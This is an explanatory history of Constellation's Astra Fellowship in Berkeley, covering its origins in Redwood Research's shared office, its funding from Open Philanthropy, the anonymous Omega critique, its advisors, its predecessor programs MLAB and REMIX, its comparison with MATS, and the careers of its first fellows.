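# The founding of Constellation's Astra Fellowship

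## What was Constellation before it ran a fellowship?

The Astra Fellowship is a program in Berkeley, California, in which fellows research AI safety with guidance from an experienced advisor. Constellation, a research center in the same city, announced the program in October 2023 and began the first round in January 2024.

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe and lasting harm. Constellation now lists three such harms: a permanent loss of human control to AI systems, mass deaths or human extinction, and entrenched large-scale authoritarian rule. People in the field expect them mainly from transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Much of their work is technical. Alignment researchers, for instance, look for ways to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Astra is a field-building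 program, meaning it tries to increase the number and skill of the people who do such research, but Constellation started out as an office.

### A shared office

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that began work on alignment in 2021, created Constellation and at first ran it. Nate Thomas was Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris its chief technology officer and Bill Zito its chief operating officer. Thomas sat on Redwood's board with two outsiders, Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of alignment, and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supplied most of Redwood's known funding.

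In a hiring post from those years, Redwood Research said it had created the office "to foster knowledge-sharing and collaboration between longtermist organizations", meaning groups that give great weight to humanity's far future. Staff from ARC, Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety nonprofit, often worked there. The post advertised five kinds of job. Only one was for researchers and engineers, three were for the office alone (an operations manager, a "member experience" manager and a sous chef), and one was for a generalist who would split the week between Redwood and Constellation.

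Redwood similarly reported in its tax filing for 2022, which Intellispect's *Redwood Research Group Inc* reproduces, that it hosted "a handful of organizations and individuals" and put on talks, meals and community events for them. It spent $2.07 million of its $12.8 million total that year on premises, including the space its own researchers used. By June 2023, professionals from roughly 20 organizations were using the office, according to Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Constellation*.

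The Impact Job's *Constellation Institute*, an employer profile, gives Constellation's fullest explanation of why putting all these people on the same floor should help. It argues that a conference ends after a few days but a workplace runs all year, so conversations can continue and people come to trust one another. The profile says this makes Constellation a natural place for field-building, because newcomers quickly meet people who can orient them. This reasoning could lead to a fellowship that gives newcomers a desk among the researchers. But the profile uses Constellation's present name, Constellation Institute, so it probably dates from well after Astra began, and the reasoning may have come later than the decision to run a fellowship.

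There is little evidence that the arrangement works. On its donation page, *Constellation Institute, Inc*, the center reports that many researchers credit collaboration there with improving their research or even changing its direction, but it gives no numbers and is trying to raise money. In 2023, a member of ARC Evals, ARC's group for testing AI models (now the independent organization METR), gave a more concrete example, writing that the office had spared the group from having to find its own space while it was getting started. The writer admitted to not being impartial about Redwood. Having a ready-made office is also a more modest benefit than the exchange of ideas that Redwood had in mind.

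### Early funding and the Omega critique

In spring 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published a long critique of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in AI safety write. Omega had traced just over $21 million in funding for Redwood since 2021, of which $20 million came from Open Philanthropy and $1.27 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder. A further $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund never arrived. About a third of the $21 million, or $7 million, went to running Constellation. Thomas used the same fraction in his reply.

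The true total was somewhat higher. ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, a digest of the organization's tax filings, records contributions of $13.9 million in 2021 and just under $12 million in 2022. If all of Open Philanthropy's $20 million arrived in those two years, it made up about 77 percent of contributions. This is only an estimate, because the digest doesn't list contributions by donor.

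Omega objected to how close Open Philanthropy had become to Redwood, its grantee. Karnofsky held one of three seats on Redwood's board, Open Philanthropy staff worked out of Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. Omega feared that Open Philanthropy could not judge Redwood impartially, and thought poorly controlled conflicts of interest might partly explain why such a young organization had received so much money. Omega also thought that because Open Philanthropy already knew Redwood's plans at first hand, Redwood had less reason to write up its research for evaluators who lacked that knowledge.

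ProPublica lists Karnofsky as a director until November 2023, and Open Philanthropy disclosed that some of its staff worked from the office. The rent is harder to confirm. Redwood reported no income from services in 2022 and $343,734 in 2023. Desk fees would normally count as income from services, but the figures do not show who paid.

One commenter replied that funders often take board seats and that doing so is responsible. The commenter's example was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, whose venture investors were later criticized for having no board seats. This seems right as a point about oversight, and Thomas's reply partly supports it. He wrote that Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, had told him several times that they worried about Redwood growing before it was clear about what research it wanted to produce. The funder's people were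 watching closely and gave good advice, but Thomas went ahead anyway and now thought he had been wrong.

The argument does not address Omega's other worry, which was about the next grant. Someone who has helped steer an organization is badly placed to decide whether it deserves more money, even if they steered it well. Thomas did not discuss this conflict of interest, as another reader of the exchange pointed out. But Omega gave no evidence that the ties had changed any particular grant decision.

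Its second charge was that people in the office felt pressure to conform or defer, for example in conversation over lunch. Omega had heard this from ten or more people, five of them members of Constellation. When a reader asked what it meant, Omega explained that people felt they had to behave as they thought the funders and senior leaders wanted. Omega thought the pressure was stronger at Constellation than at Open Philanthropy's own offices or at Lightcone, another shared workspace. If true, this would matter a good deal for an office whose stated purpose was the free exchange of ideas, especially one about to bring in junior researchers.

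The reader who had asked objected that the charge was worded too broadly to mean much, because every organization puts some social pressure on its members. Omega conceded that the matter was hard to judge and revised the text. The ARC Evals member wrote that they had never felt a need to defer at Constellation, but added that their experience was weak evidence about everyone else's because they were happy to hold their ground. Zito, who was by then helping to run Constellation, answered that its mission depended on its being a good place to work and talk. He asked for feedback by email and mentioned that members already had an anonymous form. He put off a fuller response until Omega published its promised separate critique of Constellation.

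That critique had not appeared when Omega looked back on its first two pieces in *Omega's Shortform* and announced a short break from writing criticism. Meanwhile, Omega's anonymity had itself become an issue. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a post on the same forum, accepted that unnamed critics can be useful for whistleblowing but argued that an organization should ordinarily be able to face its accuser, and that anonymous attacks invite abuse. This objection has little bearing on the board seat, which anyone can look up, but much more on the accounts of the ten or so unnamed people, which nobody outside Omega can check.

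### Separation from Redwood

In June 2023 Open Philanthropy awarded $3 million for the Berkeley office and, on the grant page, called Constellation "a project of Redwood Research". When it made its next award, $3.2 million for general support in April 2024, it called Constellation "an independent research center".

Constellation separated from Redwood in 2023, though neither the grant pages nor the tax records give the exact day. Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*, which summarizes the new organization's first tax filing, reports that Constellation became its own corporation and began operating that year. Redwood transferred the program along with $4.34 million in other assets and grant money restricted to Constellation's use. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc* dates the tax-exemption ruling to January 2024, when the first Astra fellows were due. Such rulings usually apply retroactively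 to the date of formation, so this one is weak evidence of when the work began.

Salaries narrow down the timing further. ProPublica records that Thomas received $183,333 from Redwood and $91,091 from a related organization in 2023, and LucidoData's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists the same $91,091 as his pay from Constellation. His Constellation salary the following year was $274,975. At $275,000 a year, the amount Redwood paid him is almost exactly eight months' salary. The same calculation for James Bregan, who had been Redwood's head of Constellation operations, gives seven months at $250,000. If each of them switched payrolls in one step, Bregan moved at the start of August 2023 and Thomas at the start of September, some weeks before Constellation advertised Astra. This is an inference from round numbers, and a gradual handover could have produced similar ones.

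It does fit how Constellation presented itself that autumn. In their announcement of 26 October, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship, in Berkeley*, AF, billz and colleagues (2023) described Constellation as a research center and did not call it a Redwood project. They wrote that it had "helped run" two earlier training programs, MLAB and REMIX, and referred to REMIX as Redwood's. Thomas was one of the four authors.

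Thomas had changed jobs by then, if the payroll dates are right. Redwood Research describes him as a cofounder who was its chief executive for two years and then ran Constellation. Shlegeris succeeded him at Redwood, and Nicole Ross is now Constellation's interim chief executive. The two organizations still had people in common. Thomas stayed on as chair of Redwood's board, and in 2024 Bregan was Redwood's unpaid secretary and treasurer while earning $249,664 at Constellation. Cause IQ classes Constellation as a subordinate organization of Redwood but doesn't explain what control, if any, the label implies. Constellation is independent in the sense that it is a corporation with its own payroll and bank balance, but it would be a stretch to call it independent in any stronger sense.

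Christiano left Redwood's board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left in November, but the board still had a tie to the funder through Cotra, who had joined that year and stayed until August 2024.

### Who paid for the first fellowship?

Open Philanthropy's largest awards to Constellation were two grants totaling $16.75 million, which Good Ventures' *Constellation* dates to June 2024. They were also the first whose stated purposes included programs like Astra. Open Philanthropy wrote that the money would support research, workshops on alignment, and field-building "such as residencies and fellowship programs". The June 2023 grant had been for an office, and the April 2024 grant for general support.

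Open Philanthropy's April and June 2024 grants came too late to have paid for Astra's first cohort, which was due to start on 8 January 2024. None of the grant descriptions mentions Astra by name.

Older money could have covered it, because Constellation took in $5.96 million in 2023, spent only $2.81 million, and entered January 2024 with $4.48 million in assets. Redwood's transfer made up 73 percent of the year's income. Another $1.06 million came from services, presumably mostly fees from the organizations that used the office, and about $550,000 came from other contributions. Cause IQ does not list who originally gave Redwood the restricted money. Open Philanthropy's $3 million of June 2023 is the obvious candidate, and if all of it passed to Constellation, Open Philanthropy supplied about half of the new corporation's first-year income.

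Open Philanthropy's share of Constellation's income can't be estimated for 2024, even roughly. LucidoData puts Constellation's income that year at $12.6 million and Holdings at $13.1 million. Open Philanthropy's awards for the year total $19.95 million, more than either figure, so Constellation must have booked some of the money in another year.

Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* page is the only direct evidence of another funder. According to the page, Constellation recommended its Astra invitees to AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, which decided to give accepted applicants $15,000 each for ten weeks of independent research. For the 20 or so fellows Constellation planned to take, that would be around $300,000. The page does not mention where the charity got the money. Constellation had also promised to cover housing and travel, and it was already paying for the office and staff.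 Those costs would have come out of the $4.48 million, which included whatever remained of the funds Redwood had passed on.

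## How did Astra differ from the Visiting Researcher Program launched with it?

Constellation launched two programs for the winter of 2024 that differed mainly in who guided the research. Astra fellows worked on a project with an experienced advisor, while visiting researchers continued their existing projects from Constellation's office.

Thomas, Alexandra Bates, someone posting as AF, and billz (presumably Zito) announced both programs together. They gave the programs a single aim, "growing and supporting the ecosystem of people working on AI safety". They didn't say which program served which part of that aim, but Astra seems meant to grow the field and the visiting program to support people already in it.

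A footnote offered some evidence that Constellation could do this. More than 15 people from its earlier programs were working on AI safety, at employers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood itself. Readers could not calculate a success rate because the total number of participants was not given.

| | Astra Fellowship | Visiting Researcher Program |
|---|---|---|
| Places | About 20 | About 20 |
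| Dates in 2024 | 8 January to 1 April (12 weeks) | 8 January to 1 March (just under 8 weeks) |
| Research | A project with an experienced advisor | The visitor's existing research |
| Housing and travel | Paid | Paid |
| Stipend | Yes | None announced |

The start and end dates of both programs were flexible.

### Money and supervision

The stipend was the $15,000 grant from AI Safety Support. The charity was not an independent source of money, because Open Philanthropy, Constellation's main funder, recommended $617,000 to it for people taking part in Astra, according to the grant page *AI Safety Support Astra Fellowship*.

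That is a lot for a program with about 20 places. It would pay for 41 grants of $15,000, or 34 if the charity had paid the same weekly rate for twelve weeks instead of ten. Constellation may have taken more fellows than planned, some may have stayed longer, or the charity may have kept part of the money for its costs. Open Philanthropy notes only that the amount changed in July 2024, three months after the program was due to end.

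Constellation let each advisor choose when and how to work with their fellows. It told applicants that most advisors would often be working in the office, without guaranteeing weekly meetings. It promised regular talks by senior researchers, social events with Constellation's members, and chances to get feedback on research. A fellow with a busy advisor would therefore have had other people to ask, though none of them had agreed to supervise the project.

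### Two applicants

Suppose a software engineer has been reading about AI safety for a year and wants to work on it. The visiting program would give her a desk among experts but no assigned project. In Astra, she would have an advisor who knew which questions were worth three months of her time and could warn her early if an experiment was likely to fail. If she had never trained a model, she might also get help beforehand, since Constellation said it might offer tutorials to fellows who wanted to work through the curriculum of MLAB, Redwood's machine learning engineering course.

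Suppose a doctoral student is halfway through a thesis on how to govern AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He already has a topic, a supervisor and probably an income, so a second advisor and project could easily get in the way. But he lacks a group of people nearby who know the subject, and the visiting program would give him two months with them. Alan Chan, whom Constellation lists among its 2024 visitors, was in much the same position. He was finishing a doctorate at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and used his visit to outline infrastructure that could make AI agents more reliable and trustworthy.

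The engineer could use the office to quickly learn who works on what and which ideas people take seriously. The student already knows much of that and would be looking there for criticism or a coauthor. *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation*, a 2025 call for applications, describes how collaborations are supposed to start: someone explains their work over lunch, another person suggests an idea or offers to help, and soon they are working together. The call is an advertisement and gives no indication of how often such lunches lead to anything.

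An experienced researcher with a good project but no salary is a third kind of applicant, and harder to place. The visiting program would seem to suit him, but it would house him for two months without paying him, while Astra paid its fellows. Open Philanthropy describes Astra as pairing "independent AI safety researchers" with advisors, which suggests that not all the fellows were newcomers like the engineer. The offer of MLAB tutorials suggests that some were. Probably the first cohort had both, and for some applicants the choice of program would have depended on money as much as on experience.

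### A short timetable

AF and colleagues posted the announcement ten and a half weeks before both programs began, in two versions whose text differs only in the application deadline. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum gives 17 November. On LessWrong, another discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* gives 10 November.

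Constellation most likely extended the deadline by a week and updated only one of the posts. Organizers postpone deadlines far more often than they move them up, so 17 November was probably the final date. But neither version mentions an extension, and a typo would produce the same discrepancy. The LessWrong post did contain other mistakes. Its main link to Astra led to the visiting program's page until a reader pointed this out.

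The earlier deadline was just over eight weeks before the start and the later one just over seven, so the difference matters little for what followed. Constellation expected to tell applicants within a week whether they had reached a second round, and to make final decisions by 1 December. Someone accepted that day would have had 38 days, including Christmas, to get to Berkeley.

The doctoral student might have managed this, since he could bring his work with him. The engineer would have had to resign or persuade her employer to give her three months' leave, and an applicant from abroad might also have needed a visa. The flexible dates would have helped, but the timetable probably still favored people who were between commitments, which is a real drawback in a program meant to bring new people into the field. It is impossible to tell whether it kept many good applicants away without figures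 on who applied.

### The first advisors

Much of what is known about the first advisors comes from comments that Ryan Kidd left under the announcement. Kidd helped run MATS, an older mentored program that was recruiting for the same winter, and he was explaining to a reader how it differed from Astra. He had an interest in making MATS look good, so he was probably being candid when he wrote that Astra was "an obviously better choice" for people interested in certain fields.

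Four of the advisors Kidd named worked on technical safety: Shlegeris of Redwood, Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and Owain Evans. All four were also mentoring for MATS. For governance, meaning the rules and institutions that might keep AI development safe, he named Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, both then at OpenAI, along with staff at ARC Evals and Open Philanthropy.

Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden of Open Philanthropy advised on forecasting and strategy, which Kidd called "worldview investigations". This includes questions such as when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly it might change things. ARC Evals advised on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be. Rob Long advised on AI ethics.

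At least some of these arrangements went ahead. On Constellation's current page for the program, *Astra Fellowship*, members of the first cohort recall working with Shlegeris, Kokotajlo, and METR (formerly ARC Evals).

Four of the ten people Kidd named worked for Redwood or Open Philanthropy, so the close ties that Omega had criticized that spring extended to the fellowship. Astra now gave some junior researchers an advisor who worked for the funder. This was a sensible way to learn forecasting, since Open Philanthropy employed some of the best-known people doing it, but it might also make a fellow hesitate to disagree.

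A different complaint came from Chipmonk, a LessWrong reader who had expected the advisors to cover more subjects and asked whether Constellation would add others. An organizer replied that it might add a few over the coming weeks and that some advisors had chosen not to appear on the website, and invited suggestions of missing subjects.

A second commenter, whom Chipmonk addressed as mesa, then made the complaint more specific. Most of the listed advisors seemed to work on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or on evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behavior. Others seemed to think about alignment much as Paul Christiano did. Christiano studies how to keep supervising AI systems built with roughly today's methods once they are more capable than their supervisors.

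Mesa thought two other approaches were missing. One was agent foundations, which tries to work out mathematically what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about itself. Mesa gave John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski as examples. The other was formal world-models, which a researcher known as Davidad works on. He wants mathematical descriptions of the world that people could use to check whether an AI system's actions are safe. Chipmonk agreed, and asked especially for agent foundations.

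Mesa did not press the point hard, acknowledging that some advisors seemed interested in s-risks (the danger of suffering on an enormous scale), which didn't fit the pattern. Mesa also conceded that researchers of the missing kinds were very few and might not be free to advise anyone. Constellation's organizers did not make this argument. They had asked which subjects were missing but didn't reply when mesa and Chipmonk told them.

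The names in Kidd's comments partly support the complaint. The four technical advisors he named were all known for experiments on existing models, and none for agent foundations. But the other six people he named worked on governance, forecasting or ethics, so the list was fairly broad if subjects outside technical alignment are included. Kidd was also choosing names to compare Astra with MATS, so the fact that he didn't mention someone is only weak evidence that they weren't part of Astra.

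The shortage of people is a reasonable excuse for a program with 20 places, but it doesn't fit well with the aim of growing the field. It is hard for small subjects to grow if fellowships only offer subjects that already have plenty of senior researchers. Constellation also had links to agent foundations. Garrabrant and Demski worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff had often worked in the building. Constellation may have asked such people and been turned down, or some of them may have been among the advisors who preferred not to appear on the website.

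### What became of the visiting program

The Visiting Researcher Program continued as the Visiting Fellows program, now the Visiting Fellowship. Constellation doesn't state the connection, but its descriptions of the two nearly match. In *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*, an older Constellation overview of its programs, visiting fellows come to meet leading researchers, exchange ideas and find collaborators while continuing their own work in Berkeley. The 2023 description by AF and colleagues differs mainly in using "researchers" where the overview has "professionals".

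The people who came in 2024 fit the broader term. Constellation names five of them, including Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who researched how liability and insurance could push AI developers to behave responsibly. Constellation presumably picked visitors it was especially proud of, so these five may not be typical. Still, neither Sevilla nor Saxena needed an advisor the way the engineer would have.

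The program also grew quickly. The original plan was for about 20 people to stay for less than eight weeks, but Constellation said in a job advertisement that it had brought in over 100 researchers for three months or more during 2024. By 2025 it was taking a new group every quarter, for stays of three to six months. The timetable was also a little less tight, with applications closing on 13 June for the group starting in September.

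The 2025 call for applications distinguishes the two kinds of program more clearly than the original announcement did. It describes the visiting program as a chance to work from Constellation "as opposed to a mentorship program or a job". The ideal applicant already had funding and either had a mentor or could work without one. Constellation particularly wanted people from outside the San Francisco Bay Area who had not spent much time in the office before.

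Those terms still largely apply. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* offers housing, travel, weekday lunches and dinners, and use of the office at any hour, but no stipend. Fellows should generally come in at least three days a week, though no activity is required, and they can stay for up to six months in any two years. Constellation may help applicants who can't afford to come unpaid by finding funding or arranging a paid residency. The older overview describes the residency as a separate year-long salaried position for experienced people pursuing their own work.

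That overview lists Astra under past programs. The Visiting Researcher Program was much easier to keep going than Astra because it didn't need stipends or senior researchers willing to supervise.

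## What shortage of researchers was Astra meant to relieve?

AF and colleagues did not name a shortage. They wrote about growing the ecosystem of people in AI safety but did not explain what was holding the field back or why a fellowship would help. The organizers' writing from earlier years, how their previous programs went, and an exchange with a MATS organizer under the announcement suggest that the field had too few experienced people to guide the research of its many willing newcomers.

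### Three bottlenecks in 2021

In October 2021 Redwood Research took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader asked what would have to happen for alignment to employ a thousand machine learning researchers and engineers. Thomas answered that three things limited the field. It needed more projects that were both doable and likely to help, institutions that made it easy to work together, and people who would take on the problem once such institutions existed. Redwood was concentrating on institutions.

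Thomas estimated that in 2021 about 100 people worked on alignment because they wanted to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. He guessed that 30 were in alignment organizations, 30 in industry labs, 30 in universities and 10 on their own. He thought another 30 to 100 people would start if the right institutions existed. These were rough guesses, and he rounded the total to the nearest power of ten, so it could have been anywhere from about 30 to 300.

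If these numbers are right, good institutions could have doubled the field to about 200 people without persuading anyone new. That would still have been only a fifth of the number the reader had asked about. Thomas wanted the pool of potential researchers to grow a lot, and looked to Open Philanthropy and university student groups to enlarge it.

Two other answers in the thread are more relevant to what Astra later offered. In one, Redwood's staff put hiring first among the obstacles they expected Redwood to face over the next five years. They expected trouble finding people who could lead machine learning projects, carry them out, and reason about which alignment problems to work on. In the other, about universities, a Redwood staff member wrote that people had basically only learned to think well about alignment by spending a very long time thinking about the risks and discussing them with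 other interested people. If that is right, a few months among people who already work on alignment might help train new researchers, since a reading list won't produce many.

Universities offered little of this. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss how small the field was in 2021, and Shlegeris recalls that even when graduate students were very worried about AI takeover, their advisors generally weren't. A doctorate is the usual way to learn research from someone experienced, but these students' supervisors often couldn't judge whether a project would reduce the risk. Shlegeris was an Astra advisor and is remembering events from years before, but his account fits Thomas's view at the time that universities were less promising places for alignment work than specialized organizations.

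### What MLAB and REMIX taught

Redwood's first training program focused on engineering skills. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021) advertised about 20 places on a three-week course in January 2022, which Redwood ran with Lightcone. Buck Shlegeris, cited here as "Buck", designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a cofounder of the coding school App Academy. The course had 28 participants. When Redwood announced a second round for August 2022, with about 40 places, it said the first had attracted many more applicants than it could take.

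Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, mostly building well-known systems from scratch. In the first week they wrote an image-recognition network, and in the second they rebuilt BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. The third week covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and ways to split a large model across several processors. Redwood wanted strong programmers with about a year of university applied mathematics.

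Some participants were surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris had done this deliberately, because he thought alignment research on machine learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people might as well learn the skills first and apply them later.

On the podcast, Shlegeris attributes about 70 percent of the motive for MLAB to helping people already interested in AI safety get jobs in it and do those jobs better, and a smaller part to winning over people who weren't interested. So MLAB, like Thomas's estimate, rested on the assumption that willing people existed. Shlegeris is less reliable on the details, remembering about 40 participants and a plan to start in December 2021, whereas Redwood's posts from the time give 28 and January 2022.

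REMIX, held in the winter of 2022–23, was closer to actual research. Redwood Research describes it as a month-long program on mechanistic interpretability, which traces a model's behavior to its internal parts. For example, given the text "Bob and Alice went to the store, and Alice gave an apple to", a small version of GPT-2 predicts "Bob". Redwood's researchers had traced which parts of the model produce that prediction, and they wanted participants to do the same for other behaviors.

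In its call for applicants, Redwood Research said it expected to accept 30 to 50 people and did not ask for experience in interpretability. Participants would spend a week learning Redwood's tools and repeating some of its earlier results, then do research in small groups. Redwood planned to require them to check any serious finding with causal scrubbing, an algorithm it had developed to derive tests from a proposed explanation. The algorithm can show that an explanation is wrong but can't confirm that it is right.

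Redwood also hoped to hire some of the participants and to practice running large joint projects. Shlegeris wrote in the call that he personally expected the research to be worthwhile, but saw strong reasons to doubt it. He added that the decision was based partly on "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people.

### How many went on to safety jobs?

Participants in the second round of MLAB gave it an average of 9.2 out of 10 when Redwood asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague. Jobs are better evidence than ratings, and after the first round Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants. A fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of attendees were students who could not have started a job right away.

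Judging from Redwood's posts, the three rounds had about 100 to 120 participants in total, assuming the second MLAB and REMIX filled up as planned and nobody attended twice. The 15 or so alumni whom AF and colleagues counted in safety jobs by October 2023 would then be around one in seven.

This probably understates the success rate. The 15 worked at seven named organizations, so the count leaves out anyone doing safety research elsewhere, and many of the students may still have been studying. Shlegeris later guessed that perhaps most MLAB participants had ended up working on AI safety. He added that many of them would have done so anyway, which is the main reason neither figure measures what the programs achieved.

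Beth Barnes, the ARC Evals founder who had defended Constellation that spring, wrote that Redwood's community building had been her group's biggest single source of hires, having supplied three employees and two people on work trials. She had also taken MLAB and called it the best learning experience she'd had by a fairly wide margin.

Barnes, who described herself as socially very close to Redwood, also counted people who had worked at Redwood or only applied there, so some of the five may never have attended either program. But she was in a good position to know about her own group's hiring, and five people is a lot for a small organization.

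### The complaint about mentoring

Omega thought well of MLAB as a way to recruit people but not of REMIX. It wrote that Redwood had brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply methods Redwood was about to give up. Omega concluded from conversations that many of their projects had too little research mentoring and failed in ways Redwood could have foreseen and avoided.

Omega did not identify the people it had talked to or the projects that failed. Its figure of 30 to 50 matches the range in Redwood's call, so it may be the planned size rather than the number of people who came.

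The organizers had at least intended to supervise participants. When a prospective applicant asked whether participants would direct their own research, Redwood Research replied that its staff would direct it by default and that nobody needed to bring a plan. But Redwood had few staff. Omega counted ten researchers there in spring 2023, so each would have had three to five participants even if every researcher had helped. Redwood also planned to have some participants lead teams and give the others research advice. These team leaders would arrive early to learn the tools, but they too could be new to interpretability.

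In his reply to Omega, Thomas wrote that Redwood's fast growth had put stress on managers with little experience, though he did not mention REMIX. Barnes, who was much friendlier to Redwood than Omega was, also said it often provided little management.

Projects may also have failed because mechanistic interpretability itself was unpromising. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they had already become more pessimistic about it before REMIX began. During a week's break in the program, Shlegeris wondered whether the approach made sense at all, and grew more skeptical. If his doubts were right, better mentoring would not have saved many of the projects, though an experienced mentor might have steered participants toward easier questions. I expect Omega's charge is at least partly true, because REMIX had too few staff for its participants and Redwood's own leaders admitted to weak management.

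### From skills to supervision

It is fairly natural to infer that Astra was a response to the limits of MLAB and REMIX, though neither Thomas nor anyone else at Constellation wrote that it was. A bootcamp can teach a good programmer to build a language model in three weeks, but it gives her little practice in choosing a question, noticing that an experiment is unproductive, or deciding when to stop. REMIX gave some of this practice, but for about a month, on one subject, and with few supervisors.

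On the podcast, Greenblatt blames many of Redwood's mistakes in interpretability on bad instincts about how to direct research, including when to give up on something. He doesn't think reading a blog post on how to do research correctly would have prevented them. An advisor who has already made such mistakes is more likely to help.

Meanwhile, engineering courses were becoming easier to find. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week course based on MLAB's curriculum for spring 2023, following others in Cambridge, Berkeley and Boston. With these courses available, another bootcamp from Constellation would have added less than the first one.

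Redwood alone could not have supplied many advisors. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, it had planned to double its technical staff every six months, and grew from about six people in mid-2021 to around 20 a year later, including interns. It then shrank to four full-time staff during 2023. Astra instead drew its advisors from several organizations. If the ten people Kidd named had shared 20 fellows equally, each would have had two, compared with three to five participants per researcher at REMIX.

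A simpler explanation for the change of format is that many senior researchers already worked in the office Constellation ran, so a mentored program was easy for it to offer, whatever the field most needed. Constellation now describes Astra as pairing "emerging researchers with senior advisors", which fits a shortage of supervision, but this wording came later and fits a program that began out of convenience equally well.

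A mentored program also takes senior researchers, who are the hardest people to find, away from their own work. Omega thought technical AI safety had an acute shortage of senior staff who could manage teams or develop research agendas, and one of Omega's critics agreed that senior researchers were among the biggest bottlenecks. Mentoring is worth their time if enough fellows go on to lead research themselves, but twelve weeks is only long enough to begin preparing them for that.

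### Was there room for Astra beside MATS?

MATS was already offering supervised research on a larger scale. For its winter 2022 cohort, SERI MATS advertised remote training and a research sprint, followed by an in-person program in Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund separately provided stipends of $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the in-person part. By the time Constellation announced Astra, MATS had run cohorts of 30, 58 and 60, for a total of 148 places. That was more than Thomas's estimate for the whole field two years earlier.

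Jay Bailey, a reader of the Astra announcement, asked why someone would choose Astra over MATS, or MATS over Astra. Kidd answered for MATS, mostly citing its size and support. MATS expected 50 to 60 people that winter, against Astra's 20 or so. Its staff coached scholars on their research, and it offered workshops on research strategy and a four-month extension, which about half of each earlier cohort had joined. Kidd compared the program to an accelerated PhD that trained future "research leads", whom Redwood had found hard to hire. He also pointed to organizations that had come out of the alumni network, such as Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior.

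But MATS had no counterparts that winter to Astra's advisors on governance, AI ethics and forecasting, so it was no substitute for someone who wanted to spend three months forecasting AI progress with Open Philanthropy's researchers. It did have mentors for evaluations, though none from ARC Evals. Kidd was comparing only the two programs, so we can't tell from his answer whether governance researchers could have trained somewhere else.

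The case is weaker for technical research, where four of Astra's advisors were also mentoring for MATS. Astra added places only if these advisors took on more people than they would have through MATS alone. Otherwise, it just moved some of their mentees to a different office. Neither Kidd nor Constellation said how many people the four advisors took on, so it isn't possible to tell which happened.

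Alexandra Bates, replying to Bailey for Constellation, thought the main differences between Astra and MATS were the location and the advisors, most of whom the programs did not share. MATS had also advertised a program in Berkeley the year before, so the difference in location was mainly the building and the researchers in it. This could matter a good deal if people learn to think about alignment through long conversations with others who care about it. The building and its researchers are also the part of Astra that MATS would have found hardest to copy.

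Later demand suggests there was room for both MATS and Astra. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Redwood Research directs people looking for a fellowship to both programs. None of this shows how many good applicants MATS was turning away in late 2023, when the field was smaller.

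Many people may apply to a program even if employers don't need more researchers. MATS's results are somewhat better evidence of that need. In its call for summer 2026, MATS reported that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Because the program is so selective, many of them would presumably have found safety jobs without it, but the field did at least have work for them.

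## What became of the first fellows and of the program?

Constellation says over 80 percent of the first Astra fellows now work full-time in AI safety. It lists Redwood, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among their employers.

### What the 80 percent figure can bear

Constellation gives the percentage but not the size of the cohort. If it filled the 20 or so places it had planned, over 80 percent means at least 17 people. The cohort may have been larger, since the stipend budget would have covered 34 to 41 fellows. Over 80 percent would then be at least 28 people in a cohort of 34, or at least 33 in a cohort of 41.

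Constellation has also changed how it words the result. In its 2025 job posting, it wrote that over 80 percent had "transitioned to full-time roles at top AI safety organizations". On the program page, it describes them as "now working" in such roles, and in an April 2026 post it wrote that 80 percent had "landed" full-time roles after Astra. Someone who took a safety job in 2024 and left a year later would count as having landed a role but not as now working in one. Someone who already had a safety job before Astra would not count as having transitioned. In a group of 20, one person changes the result by five percentage points, so separate counts would probably have given different numbers. Constellation most likely counted once, in 2025 or earlier, and has reworded the result since.

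None of the versions shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. Constellation chose them from its applicants, presumably for their promise as safety researchers. Its 2023 acceptance rate is unknown, but cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate of 3 to 10 percent for selective full-time programs today. People admitted at rates that low tend to have other options.

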